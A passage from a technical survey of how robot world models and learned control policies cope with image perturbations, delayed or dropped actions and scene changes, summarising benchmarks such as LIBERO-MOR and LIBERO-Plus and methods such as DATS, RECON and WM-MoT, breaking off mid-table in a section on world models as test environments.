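Two kinds of change targeted the policy, which gave it more chances to come first in this count, but the result still matters for a surprise alarm. Changes aimed at the predicted dynamics increase the mismatch that the alarm measures. Changes aimed at the policy or value, which were the most damaging in 72 of 80 cases, may not increase it as much. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test their alarm on such changes, so its success with random faults does not show that it would catch deliberate ones.

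Zhang and colleagues tested simpler defences, including image compression and median filtering. These restored some of the lost performance, but less when the researchers calculated the image changes with the defence taken into account. A fair test of a surprise alarm would also use changes calculated with the alarm taken into account.

Performance also depended on when and how often the images were changed. On four Control Suite tasks, Dreamer's performance was 0.59 when dynamics-targeted changes affected every image, 0.75 when they affected only the first half of an episode, and 0.80 when they affected only the second half. Early errors can remain in the latent state and affect later decisions. Performance was 0.95 when only every fourth image was changed, probably because the clean images between them corrected the latent state.

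### Tracing a failure back to its cause

A small mismatch can ruin an episode even when a larger one does no harm. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the mismatches that lowered the score. In one game of Atari Pong, the agent saw a black screen at 15 of about 1,860 steps, and its final score dropped from 21 to 15. Only two of the blackouts caused the drop. The first of these came at step 536, but the agent didn't lose the point until step 600.

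The method starts from a recording of the failed run. At selected steps, it replaces what happened with the world model's version, lets the same policy continue in the world model and records the new score. It then assigns each step a Shapley value, its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the replacements could be made.

Suppose two blackouts, A and B, cost six points together. Correcting A alone recovers four points, correcting B alone recovers none, and correcting both recovers all six. A contributes four points if it comes first and six if it comes second, while B contributes zero or two:

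$$\phi_A = \frac{4 + 6}{2} = 5, \qquad \phi_B = \frac{0 + 2}{2} = 1$$

Testing every combination of 1,860 steps would be impossible, so the method divides the run into two blocks, discards any block that has no effect on the score and keeps dividing the rest. It reaches single steps after 11 rounds.

Li and colleagues planted errors in images, physics and rewards. They blacked out images in Pong. In CoinRun, a platform game from the ProcGen collection, they added gusts of wind that shortened jumps, and in another version they made coins reduce the score. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, they subtracted points at one, two or five random steps. The unmodified simulator served as the world model. In every setting, correcting the highest-ranked steps restored the full score, even in MiniGrid runs of a million steps.

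The method identifies when the damaging error occurred, but not whether it came from a corrupted image or changed physics. A blackout and a gust of wind both appear as steps with a high Shapley value. In a simulator, a tester could return to such a step and restore first the clean image and then the normal physics to see which one recovers the score.

The search works best when only a few steps matter and their effects don't cancel out. Its results are less clear-cut with learned world models, whose errors interact. In 14 Pong runs with a learned model called DIAMOND, the search had to insert an average of 2.7 real steps into the model's rollout before the model predicted the right score. Choosing steps by the size of the image error took 6.0.

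A hand-picked driving example shows why the size of the error can mislead. A car waits at a red light at night. In the video generated by OmniDreams, a driving world model, the light turns green within two seconds and the car moves forward 5.85 m, compared with 0.10 m in the reference simulation. Inserting reference images for a 0.8-second segment near the start keeps the car in place. Yet that segment had the third-smallest image error of the nine in the run, and the segment with the largest error came about three seconds after the light changed.

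The error was small because the researchers measured it on predictions that started from the reference images, and in those predictions the light stayed red. The light turned green only when OmniDreams continued from its own generated frames. A check that compares each new image with a short prediction, as the surprise alarm does, could therefore miss the problem in a model whose longer rollouts send the car through a red light.

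## Late, dropped and noisy actions

Glare and lost frames distort what a robot observes, while other faults change what it does after the planner has chosen an action. A radio link can delay a command, a packet can get lost, or a worn motor can turn less than it should. The robot can then end up in the wrong place even if the world model predicts the effect of every action correctly, because the robot doesn't carry out the actions as planned.

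Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 m/s and receives ten commands a second. With a delay of five steps, a correction takes effect half a second late, after the robot has travelled another 0.25 m. If an obstacle first appears 0.2 m ahead, no planner can stop the robot in time. Real machines have delays of this size. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020) note in *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* that hydraulic car brakes usually take more than 0.4 seconds to produce the intended deceleration. At 50 km/h, a car covers 5.6 m in 0.4 seconds.

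### Correcting the same error three times

The lost distance is only part of the problem. Suppose the doorway robot is 10 cm to the right of its charger and every command takes effect two steps late. Its world model is perfect, except that it assumes commands take effect at once. The planner therefore orders a move of 10 cm to the left. One step later the robot hasn't moved, so the planner orders the same move again, and then a third time. Positive numbers in the table are to the right of the charger:

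| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, ignoring the delay (cm) | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Resulting position (cm) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Command, counting pending moves (cm) | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting position (cm) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first robot reaches the charger at step 3 but drives past it, because it has already ordered two more moves to the left. By step 9 it is 30 cm off on the other side, and the swings keep growing. The robot overshoots because replanning, which normally corrects errors, issues the same correction three times. The second robot avoids this by subtracting the moves it has already ordered.

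### Pending actions as part of the state

The standard remedy generalises what the second robot does. Under a delay of d steps, the planner works with an extended state that includes the pending actions, meaning those it has sent but the robot hasn't yet executed:

$$x_t = (s_t, a_{t-d}, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

The oldest pending action, a_{t−d}, takes effect now. Chen, Xu and colleagues prove that a policy acting on x_t without delay produces the same sequence of states and rewards as the same policy in the delayed environment. Any method for undelayed problems can therefore, in principle, solve delayed ones.

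Including the pending actions in the state makes the set of states much larger. A robot that can move in four directions or stand still has five possible actions, so a delay of two steps gives 5² = 25 pending sequences for every original state. A delay of ten steps gives almost ten million. A method that has to learn each combination from scratch will need far more data as the delay grows.

Pending actions also contain no information about chance events that happen during the delay. Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues (2024) use a small game to show how much this can matter in *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*. The agent earns a point whenever it presses button 1 in room 1. Chance sometimes moves it to room 2, where button 1 leads to a dead end and it has to press button 2 instead. With a 10% chance of landing in room 2 and future points discounted by 1% per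 step, their formula implies that a one-step delay cuts the best achievable score by about 90%. If nothing happens by chance, the delay doesn't lower the score.

The MuJoCo tasks that many researchers use are deterministic, so an agent that knows its pending actions could in theory compensate for any delay by predicting their effects. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, therefore added 5% noise to the actions before measuring the effect of delay.

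### Delay-aware trajectory sampling, step by step

A world model offers a way around the cost of the extended state. Chen, Xu and colleagues split the delayed dynamics into two parts. The unknown part is how the robot responds to the action it executes. The known part is the queue, in which every pending action moves up one place at each step. Only the first part requires learning. Their method, Delay-Aware Trajectory Sampling (DATS), works as follows for a delay of d steps:

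1. Fill the queue with d preset actions and record a first trial with random commands.
2. Train several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and the action that the robot really executed.
3. At each step, observe the state s_t and read the d pending actions from the queue.
4. Let CEM search for the best new actions as usual, but put the pending actions in front of every candidate sequence.
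5. Roll each combined sequence out through the networks and add up the predicted rewards. The networks' disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is.
6. Put the first new action of the best candidate at the back of the queue, where it waits d steps for its turn.
7. After the trial, add the recorded transitions to the training data and return to step 2.

With a three-step delay and a 40-step plan, the doorway robot would predict 43 steps, and the planner could change only the last 40 actions. If the delay later grew to five steps, the planner would put five actions in front of the plan and use the same networks.

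DATS is based on the planner PETS. With a delay of one step, DATS did as well on four simulated tasks as PETS did without any delay. When PETS ran with the delay and ignored it, it made some progress at balancing a pole but performed poorly at making a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk. A version of PETS that had to learn the queue's behaviour from data also did much worse on the walking tasks.

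In another experiment, they trained the networks under one delay and tested them under others. The table shows the rewards for networks trained with a one-step delay. RTAC is a method without a world model, which the researchers had to retrain for every delay:

| Delay in the test | Pendulum: DATS | Pendulum: RTAC | Walker2d: DATS | Walker2d: RTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 154 | 121 | 471 | −471 |
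| 4 steps | 160 | 80 | 485 | −1,252 |
| 16 steps | 153 | −123 | 292 | −2,174 |

On the pendulum, DATS lost almost no performance when the delay was sixteen times as long as in training. Its results for Walker2d, the two-legged robot, are less certain because the standard deviations range from about 430 to 520.

DATS assumes that the delay is known, constant and a whole number of steps, and that the planner finishes computing within one step. It also requires a known reward rule, and its tests used joint positions and speeds instead of camera images. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) includes DATS among the methods that predict through the delay, and describes them as suitable when delays follow a predictable pattern.

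Long delays also give prediction errors more time to accumulate. Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent without delay, then had it predict the current state from late observations. It scored 733 on a walking task with a delay of two steps and 170 with a delay of twenty. They trained another version with the delay and gave its policy the pending actions, without predicting the current state first. That version scored 878 with a delay of two steps and 382 with a delay of twenty.

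### Fixed delay, random delay, dropout and noise

Suppose a planner sends commands A to F, one per step. The robot executes the newest command that has arrived and repeats it if nothing newer comes. A dash means that it stands still:

| Fault | What the robot executes in steps 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Fixed delay of two steps | –, –, A, B, C, D |
| Random delay (one step for A, C and E, two for B, D and F) | –, A, A, C, C, E |
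| Dropout of C | A, B, B, D, E, F |
| Noise | A, B, C, D, E, F, each slightly too strong or too weak |

A fixed delay preserves the order of commands, so the planner can determine exactly which ones will run before its next command takes effect. A random delay repeats some commands and skips others. In the example, the robot never executes B or D, because a newer command arrives at the same time as each of them. Dropout removes one command, but the next is up to date and can compensate. Noise changes the strength of a command without delaying it, so frequent replanning can correct much of the error.

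A common way to handle random delays is to hold every command until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, but the robot always reacts as slowly as in the worst case. Wikman and colleagues avoid this with a method called ACDA. Each message to the robot contains a grid of actions, with one row for each possible arrival time and further columns in case the next message is late. The robot picks the row that matches the actual delay. To choose the actions, ACDA uses a learned model to estimate which states the robot may be in when it carries them out.

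The researchers recorded delays on a university library's Wi-Fi network and replayed them in simulation. On Walker2d, ACDA scored 4,425, compared with 2,696 for the best method that assumed the worst-case delay. Part of this lead comes from how long that assumed delay is. When the researchers also tried shorter assumed delays for the other methods, ACDA still came first in 15 of 25 combinations of task and delay pattern. ACDA works best when delays change slowly, because it assumes that recent messages and the next one have the same delay.

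Success with a fixed delay doesn't guarantee success with a random one. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (Valensi, Derman and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 Atari games with delays of up to 25 steps. Delayed-Q, a method for constant delays, tended to beat an agent that ignored the delay, but did worse than that agent when the delay varied. The paper's own method, which uses a learned model to predict the effects of pending actions, had the best average score in 39 of 45 tests with constant delays and 42 of 45 with random ones. It received the current delay at every step, information that many robots lack.

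### Two places where a world model can use the wrong action

*Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how late and lost commands affect two existing world models. TD-MPC2 plans by running future actions through its predictor, so a delay makes it evaluate a sequence that the robot won't execute. Giving the predictor the true future actions improved control, but giving them only to the part that scores the plan didn't help.

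DreamerV3 updates its latent state from the new image and the previous action. If it receives the action the policy chose instead of the one the robot executed, it attributes the movement to the wrong action. Wen and colleagues had the motor controller report the executed action along with each image. Averaged over three tasks, this raised the score by 13% of the clean score under random delay and 18% under packet loss, but it made little difference under fixed delays. The benefit was unreliable for models trained on chosen actions instead of executed ones.

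For TD-MPC2, they changed what the planner sends. It normally transmits only the first action of each plan. In their version it transmits the whole plan, and the robot continues with the newest one it has until another arrives. The table gives scores for a simulated walking robot, averaged over five trained models:

| Training | What the planner sends | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Random delay | Loss and delay |
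|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | One action | 965 | 603 | 306 | 194 | 290 | 205 |
| No delay | Whole plan | 974 | 824 | 292 | 84 | 790 | 737 |
| Fixed delay of 2 steps | One action | 118 | 373 | 512 | 379 | 89 | 76 |
| Random delay of 0–3 steps | One action | 896 | 812 | 558 | 337 | 313 | 248 |

Sending the whole plan nearly tripled the score under random delay but lowered it under a fixed delay of three steps. A likely reason is that some plans still arrive promptly under random delay, while under a fixed delay the robot executes only the later, less reliable part of each plan.

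The model in the third row did fairly well at a delay of two steps, but its score fell to 118 when there was no delay. A robot trained for a single delay could therefore fall over if its network became faster. Remedies can also interfere with each other. When this model sent whole plans, its score at two steps dropped from 512 to 39, perhaps because it then compensated for the delay twice.

Wen and colleagues also retested DATS. Under random delays, packet loss and similar faults, DATS reached 17% of TD-MPC2's clean score, while TD-MPC2 with whole plans reached 73%. These scores don't allow a direct comparison of the two remedies, because DATS used its own networks, had trained only with a two-step delay and reached 27% even without faults.

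### RECON: practising recovery during training

The methods described so far compensate for a fault while the robot acts. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RECON, which tries to prepare the robot during training. RECON uses a Dreamer-type world model to train a main policy that imitates an expert. A second policy collects extra experience in situations that the model predicts poorly but that the main policy should be able to recover from. After training, the main policy acts alone, with no planner and no information about pending actions.

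The robustness test covers eight simulated tasks and three random seeds. None of the faults occurred in training:

- **Action noise:** Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.10.
- **Action delay:** one or two steps.
- **Nine other changes:** these include brief impulses, weaker actions, a 10% chance of dropping each part of an action, and changes in mass or friction.

RECON had five competitors in the clean tests, but the published robustness table includes only the closest one, CMIL. It trains the same kind of main policy without an explorer. Each cell gives CMIL's result first and RECON's second. The first two rows are scores, and the rest are success rates in per cent:

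| Task | Clean | Noise | Delay | Nine other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 / 909 | 863 / 882 | 409 / 596 | 864 / 916 |
| Walker | 421 / 594 | 402 / 573 | 133 / 185 | 379 / 515 |
| Open a drawer | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.7 | 95 / 96.7 | 100 / 92.6 |
| Close a tap | 30 / 70 | 15 / 75 | 5 / 85 | 15.6 / 66.1 |
| Press a handle | 75 / 70 | 67.5 / 77.5 | 80 / 80 | 77.8 / 86.1 |
| Hammer a nail | 0 / 2.5 | 8.3 / 6.3 | 8.3 / 26.3 | 10 / 3.9 |
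| U-shaped maze | 40 / 45 | 31.7 / 38.3 | 36.7 / 44.2 | 32.5 / 38.3 |
| PointMaze | 41.3 / 100 | 42 / 99 | 30.3 / 100 | 16 / 47 |

RECON did better than CMIL under delay on seven tasks and equally well on the eighth. Under noise and under the nine other changes, it did better on six of the eight tasks. But RECON already had much of this lead in the clean condition. On Walker, both methods kept about 31% of their clean score under delay, so RECON scored higher only because its clean score was higher. The gain in robustness is clearer on Hopper, where RECON kept 66% of its clean score and CMIL kept 45%.

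Delay harmed the two robots that have to balance far more than noise did. Neither fault made much difference to opening a drawer, and drawer tasks had also tolerated late images. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since a delay is unlikely to make RECON ten times better at hammering. The table averages the other nine changes together, so it has no separate result for dropped actions.

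### LIBERO-MOR: delay and dropout in seven robot policies

LIBERO-MOR reports dropped actions separately. Chen and colleagues tested seven VLAs on 40 simulated manipulation tasks, with 22 perturbations at three levels of severity. Each model ran 200 clean episodes and 13,200 perturbed ones. The models kept 47.72% of their clean success rate under action delay and 70.16% under dropout, averaged over models and severities. The figure for action noise is about 65%, calculated from the published averages.

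Delay did more damage than dropout in all seven models. The table gives success rates for four of them:

| Model | Clean | Delay: 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Dropout: 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35% | 73.5% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65% | 55% | 42.5% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 59% | 44% | 14.5% | 64.5% | 70% | 64% |
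| UniVLA | 79% | 51% | 34% | 15.5% | 54% | 56% | 49.5% |

Success falls steadily as the delay grows, but it hardly changes when the dropout rate rises from 5% to 20%. π0.5's success rate fell by more than 20 points at 5% dropout, and it would be odd if lost commands alone caused that drop but no larger one at 20%. Other very mild perturbations lowered its success rate by a similar amount. With light JPEG compression, for example, it succeeded 74.5% of the time. Something common to the perturbed runs may therefore account for much of the loss. Running the perturbation software at severity zero would test this.

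If about 74% is the right baseline for π0.5, dropout and a one-step delay barely reduced its success rate, while a five-step delay roughly halved it. The 70.16% figure would then overstate the damage from dropout. The severity scales for delay and dropout also differ in kind, because a delay affects every command and 20% dropout affects only one in five.

Clean tests would have been a poor guide to choosing between AVA-VLA and CogACT. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of clean episodes and CogACT in 94%, a difference of two episodes in 200. Across all perturbations, CogACT's success rate was 58.33% and AVA-VLA's was 49.67%. About three of these nearly nine points come from one perturbation, irrelevant text in the instruction, which reduced AVA-VLA's success rate to almost zero. A buyer whose robot only receives fixed instructions could ignore that part of the gap.

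The results show that late commands can ruin manipulation tasks. But all seven models are VLA policies, with no planner that could have predicted the effects of pending actions, so the results bear on world models only indirectly. A policy can still learn to account for pending actions. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) describes an add-on that feeds them into an existing robot policy and learns from ordinary demonstrations with simulated delays. On three pick-and-place tasks with a real robot, its success rate under severe delay was 60.0%, compared with 28.9% for an earlier method called RTC. These tests used controlled delays, and the paper leaves randomly varying delays to future work.

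## Robot policies trained to predict the future: are they more robust?

The seven VLAs in LIBERO-MOR output only actions, but other robot policies also learn to predict what the cameras will see next. Learning how a scene changes as the arm moves might help a policy cope better with an unfamiliar camera angle or starting position. Several teams have tested this on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with 10,030 altered versions of simulated manipulation tasks.

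### Predicting one future or comparing several

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "world-action model" for a policy that adapts a video model and learns from future observations as well as actions. It differs from both a planner's world model and an ordinary VLA. With o for observations, a for actions and c for the instruction:

$$\text{planner's world model: } p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

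$$\text{VLA: } p(a_t \mid o_t, c)$$

$$\text{world-action model: } p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid o_t, c)$$

A world-action model outputs one likely future and the action that goes with it, whereas a planner compares many actions. Suppose the doorway robot had such a policy, trained only on drives through the left doorway. If the left door were shut, the robot might still predict an image of itself beyond the door and drive toward it, because no planner compares this route with the one on the right.

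Some policies predict the future only during training, to improve their internal features, and drop the predictor afterwards. Others keep it and use its output while they act.

A world model can also choose among a policy's suggestions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight action sequences and a world model picked one, which raised success on sixteen tasks from 65% to 77%. When an untrained predictor picked instead, the robot did worse than with the VLA alone, so the gain depended on what the world model had learned. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero because none of the proposals was any good. A planner that searches for its own actions isn't limited to a policy's proposals, but it has to rely on the model's predictions for unfamiliar actions.

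### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the 40 tasks of LIBERO, a benchmark on which many VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time. They generated 14,000 versions and removed those that all or most of their test models could solve.

| Perturbation | What changes | Test instances |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position or angle of the external camera | 1,599 |
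| Robot start | Initial joint angles of the arm | 1,550 |
| Language | Wording of the instruction | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Textures of the room or table | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog or distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target object | 1,525 |

Because the researchers removed easy versions, the drop from LIBERO to LIBERO-Plus is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen changes.

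LIBERO-Plus does not test delayed or dropped actions, late images, or changes in friction or weight. An extra object may get in the arm's way, but no test deliberately blocks a path. A high score is therefore evidence of how well a policy handles unfamiliar scenes, but little evidence of how it handles late commands, which LIBERO-MOR tests.

The camera set-up also affects the scores. Fei and colleagues found that a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 55.8%, compared with 69.6% for the standard version. WorldVLA, which learns to predict the next image from the current image and an action, uses only the external camera, so its score of 25.0% is weak evidence against future prediction.

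### World-action models against VLAs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compared the two types directly. They used LIBERO-Plus and their own RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to tasks for a two-armed robot. The table shows some of their results, with retention ratios calculated from the success rates:

| Benchmark | Model | Predicts the future | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Retention ratio |
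|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | No | 96.9% | 85.7% | 88% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Cosmos-Policy | Yes | 98.5% | 82.2% | 83% |
| LIBERO-Plus | GE-Act | Yes | 94.4% | 80.3% | 85% |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | LingBot-VA | Yes | 92.1% | 74.2% | 81% |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | π0.5 | No | 78.4% | 58.6% | 75% |
| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus | X-VLA | No | 65.6% | 53.1% | 81% |

Which policy performs best depends on the benchmark. On the perturbed two-arm tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate was 21 points higher than X-VLA's, but it was already 26 points higher on the original tasks. Both policies kept 81% of their original success rate, so LingBot-VA's advantage isn't specific to the perturbations.

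The world-action models handled noise, changes in lighting and extra objects well. When Cosmos-Policy received noisy images, its predicted images showed the moving arm without the noise. LingBot-VA had much more trouble with new camera positions (28.9%) and new starting states for the robot (36.2%).

Prediction also takes time. π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce a batch of actions, while the world-action models took between 300 milliseconds and 5.2 seconds. A simulation can be paused until the actions are ready, but on a real robot the extra time adds to the delay before the robot acts.

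### Two explanations for the gains

One explanation for good results is that predicting the future teaches a policy how objects move and respond to contact, and this knowledge carries over to new scenes. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) takes this view and reports that DreamZero, a world-action model, generalised more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments on real robots.

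The other explanation is that the gains come from things that usually accompany future prediction, such as pretrained visual features, more varied data and larger networks. DreamZero, for instance, builds on a video model with 14 billion parameters. More varied data can help without any future prediction. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on about 20,000 additional recordings with varied scenes, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With new camera positions, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The gain was smaller with new starting positions for the robot, from 21.7% to 30.3%, and the recordings didn't vary those.

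Zhang and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their models differ in training data, size and design. A controlled comparison has to hold all three constant.

### Four designs on a shared baseline

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, come closest to this. Their baseline joins Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, to a network that generates actions. They added future prediction in four ways:

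| Design | How it learns about the future | What it keeps while acting |
|---|---|---|
| WM-Align | The vision-language model's image features have to predict future features | Nothing extra |
| WM-Query | 16 extra vectors inside the vision-language model summarise the future | The extra vectors |
| WM-MoT | A second network runs alongside, and the action network reads its intermediate results | The second network |
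| WM-Ext | A separate network predicts future features, and the action network reads them | The separate network |

All four predict features of the images 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead, as computed by DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. Training minimises

$$L = L_{action} + 0.1 \times (1 - \cos(\hat{z}, z))$$

where L_action is the error in the actions, ẑ the predicted features and z the real ones. The second term is zero when the two point in the same direction. The table gives the baseline's success rate on LIBERO-Plus and each design's gain or loss in percentage points:

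| Perturbation | Baseline | WM-Align | WM-Query | WM-MoT | WM-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.2% | +9.8 | +6.2 | +11.5 | +7.5 |
| Robot start | 51.4% | −1.7 | −0.8 | +2.1 | −4.6 |
| Language | 91.4% | −1.9 | −2.9 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Light | 96.0% | −1.4 | −0.9 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Background | 92.9% | +0.6 | +3.4 | +3.0 | +2.6 |
| Sensor noise | 65.3% | +6.5 | +4.2 | +7.0 | +8.9 |
| Layout | 71.3% | +2.6 | −1.8 | +3.9 | +4.6 |
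| All | 71.8% | +2.3 | +1.1 | +4.4 | +2.9 |

WM-MoT reliably outscored the baseline, with scores between 75.5% and 77.4% in three training runs, compared with 71.1% to 71.8% in three baseline runs. Camera changes and sensor noise account for about two thirds of WM-MoT's overall gain.

WM-Align and WM-Query did worse than the baseline when the instructions were reworded. Ma and colleagues suggest that predicting the future inside the vision-language model may interfere with its knowledge of language, and that a separate network avoids this. Their detailed results only partly support this explanation. They also trained each design to predict five other kinds of features. Averaged over all six kinds, WM-Ext lost 1.8 points on reworded instructions, about as much as WM-Align and WM-Query, although its predictor is a separate network. Only WM-MoT stayed close to the baseline.

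Language scores are also hard to interpret because a policy can score well while ignoring the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different target object, it usually went for the original one.

### How much comes from predicting the future?

WM-MoT has a larger network than the baseline and also receives DINOv3 features of the current image. Ma and colleagues therefore added its components one at a time:

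| Version | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.8% |
| Baseline with current DINOv3 features | 72.5% |
| WM-MoT without a prediction task | 73.6% |
| WM-MoT, trained to reproduce current features | 74.0% |
| WM-MoT, trained to predict future features | 76.2% |

The last two versions have the same network, inputs and training data, and differ only in whether the target features come from the present or the future. This difference accounts for 2.2 points, half of the total gain. The other half comes from the extra features, the larger network and the added training task. The split is approximate because the intermediate versions appear to be single training runs, but even the weakest of WM-MoT's three runs scored above 74.0%.

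Future prediction beat the baseline on LIBERO-Plus in 19 of the 24 combinations of design and target features, matched it in one and did worse in four. WM-MoT did best with features from the video encoder V-JEPA 2.1 (77.8%), but the same features lowered WM-Ext to 70.7%.

The benefit of training a policy to predict the future also depends on the policy. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0.5, which had already been trained on large amounts of robot data. On two-arm tasks in randomised scenes, π0.5 succeeded 46.4% of the time alone, 49.7% with WM-MoT and 41.0% with WM-Align. The Qwen baseline succeeded 12.7% of the time on the same tasks. Replacing it with π0.5 therefore raised the success rate about ten times as much as adding WM-MoT to π0.5 did, though the two policies differ in more than their training data.

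Future prediction is more obviously useful when objects move. On DOMINO, a benchmark in which the target slides across the table, the baseline succeeded 10.6% of the time and WM-MoT 15.5%. But WM-MoT takes 136 milliseconds per decision, compared with 103 for the baseline, so some of its forecast only makes up for the time it takes to compute.

### E0.5: predicting geometry

*E0.5* (2026) presents a world-action model from X-Era AI Lab that predicts the scene's future geometry instead of its appearance. The model builds on a network pretrained to reconstruct 3D scenes from images. During training, it predicts the depth of each pixel, the 3D position of visible points and the camera's position at the end of each batch of actions.

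E0.5, a world-action model, succeeded in 88.78% of LIBERO-Plus episodes, compared with 84.40% for π0.5 in the same comparison. It did worst when the test varied the robot's starting state (83.74%), the camera (84.37%) or the layout (85.57%). FastWAM, another world-action model, reached only 52.56%, so the label "world-action model" is a poor guide to robustness.

The LIBERO-Plus result doesn't isolate the effect of future prediction, but an experiment on RoboTwin does. The developers trained the same network with different targets, using only recordings from tidy, unchanging scenes:

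| Geometry target | Familiar scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.90% | 20.00% |
| Current geometry | 84.63% | 19.59% |
| Future geometry | 86.00% | 35.03% |

Learning the current geometry helped almost as much as learning the future in familiar scenes, but only the future target helped in randomised scenes, by about 15 points. This is the strongest controlled evidence that future prediction can improve robustness, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In shorter runs with a smaller version, success in randomised scenes was 19.84% without a geometry target. With a future target, it ranged from 7.40% to 29.20%, depending on how much weight the developers gave the prediction error.

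Other parts of the training had a larger effect. The final E0.5 model reached 79.90% in randomised scenes, 45 points more than the version in the table. Both predict future geometry with the same type of network, but the final model trained for twice as many epochs and on images that the developers had blended and altered in colour and shape. (They didn't alter the images this way for LIBERO.)

### Feedback World Model: correcting predictions during the task

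*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that does take proposed actions as input. The robot runs a diffusion policy, which starts with random actions and refines them in several steps. At each step, the world model predicts where the current actions would lead, and the program adjusts the actions slightly so that the predicted outcomes better resemble states in expert recordings.

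In an unfamiliar situation, the world model may make the same error repeatedly. The program therefore keeps a running total e_t of past errors and adds part of it to the next prediction:

$$\text{corrected prediction} = f(z_t, A_t) + g\,e_t$$

Here f is the world model, z_t the current latent state, A_t the proposed actions and g the strength of the correction. Suppose an arm moves 4 cm per step and the model always predicts 5 cm. With g = 0.5, the corrected predictions are 5, 4.5, 4.25 and 4.125 cm, so the error halves with each prediction without retraining.

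The researchers tested the method on four LIBERO-Plus tasks, without the camera and language changes:

| Perturbation | Policy alone | With corrected guidance | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot start | 45.7% | 55.6% | 19.4% |
| Light | 42.2% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Background | 59.5% | 64.9% | 42.2% |
| Layout | 67.2% | 75.2% | 12.3% |
| Sensor noise | 81.8% | 86.6% | 6.8% |

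Success rose for all five types, but as with Push-T, prediction error did not predict success well. The largest reduction in error came with the smallest gain in success.

The policy is the same in both columns, so its size and training data can't explain the gain. Guidance from an uncorrected world model helped much less. Across seven simulated tasks, including three from another benchmark, the policy alone averaged 40%, standard guidance 43% and the full method 52%. The full method also gives more weight to the parts of the latent state that the robot's actions can change, so the correction doesn't account for all of the nine-point gain over standard guidance. The correction also raised the success rate of Fast-WAM-Joint, an existing world-action model, from 77.1% to 81.4% with new robot starts.

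A blocked path would be harder to handle, because the program adds the same correction to every proposed action. Suppose the doorway robot pushes against a shut door while its model predicts a move of 25 cm. With g = 0.5, the next prediction shifts back by 12.5 cm, whether the proposed action is to push again or to drive along the wall to the other doorway. The correction reduces the prediction error at the shut door but introduces one on the open floor.

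## World models as test environments: missed grasps shown as successes

The policies in the previous section predict the future to choose better actions. A world model can also be separate from the policy and simulate the robot and its surroundings during a test. Developers do this mainly to save time. 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, says that fully evaluating one policy in a range of homes takes days to weeks and hundreds to thousands of trials. A single round of training can produce dozens of versions of a policy to compare.

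Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe such a test in *Ctrl-World*. The policy receives real starting images and an instruction, and outputs up to one second of arm movements. The world model predicts what three cameras would show during those movements, and the policy chooses its next movements based on the last predicted images. After about 20 rounds, a person watches the predicted video and decides whether the robot completed the task. Every policy can start from the same images, and nobody has to put the objects back after each run.

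### How hidden failures distort a comparison

Suppose a robot arm with policy A tries to pick up a cup 100 times and misses 30 times. A world model shows all 70 successes correctly but also shows 12 of the misses as successful grasps. The predicted success rate is then 82% instead of 70%, and the test reveals only 18 of the 30 failures.

The error can also reverse a ranking. Policy B fails less often, mostly by dropping the cup later, and the model happens to predict drops well:

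| | Real successes | Failures shown as successes | Predicted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70 | 12 of 30 | 82 |
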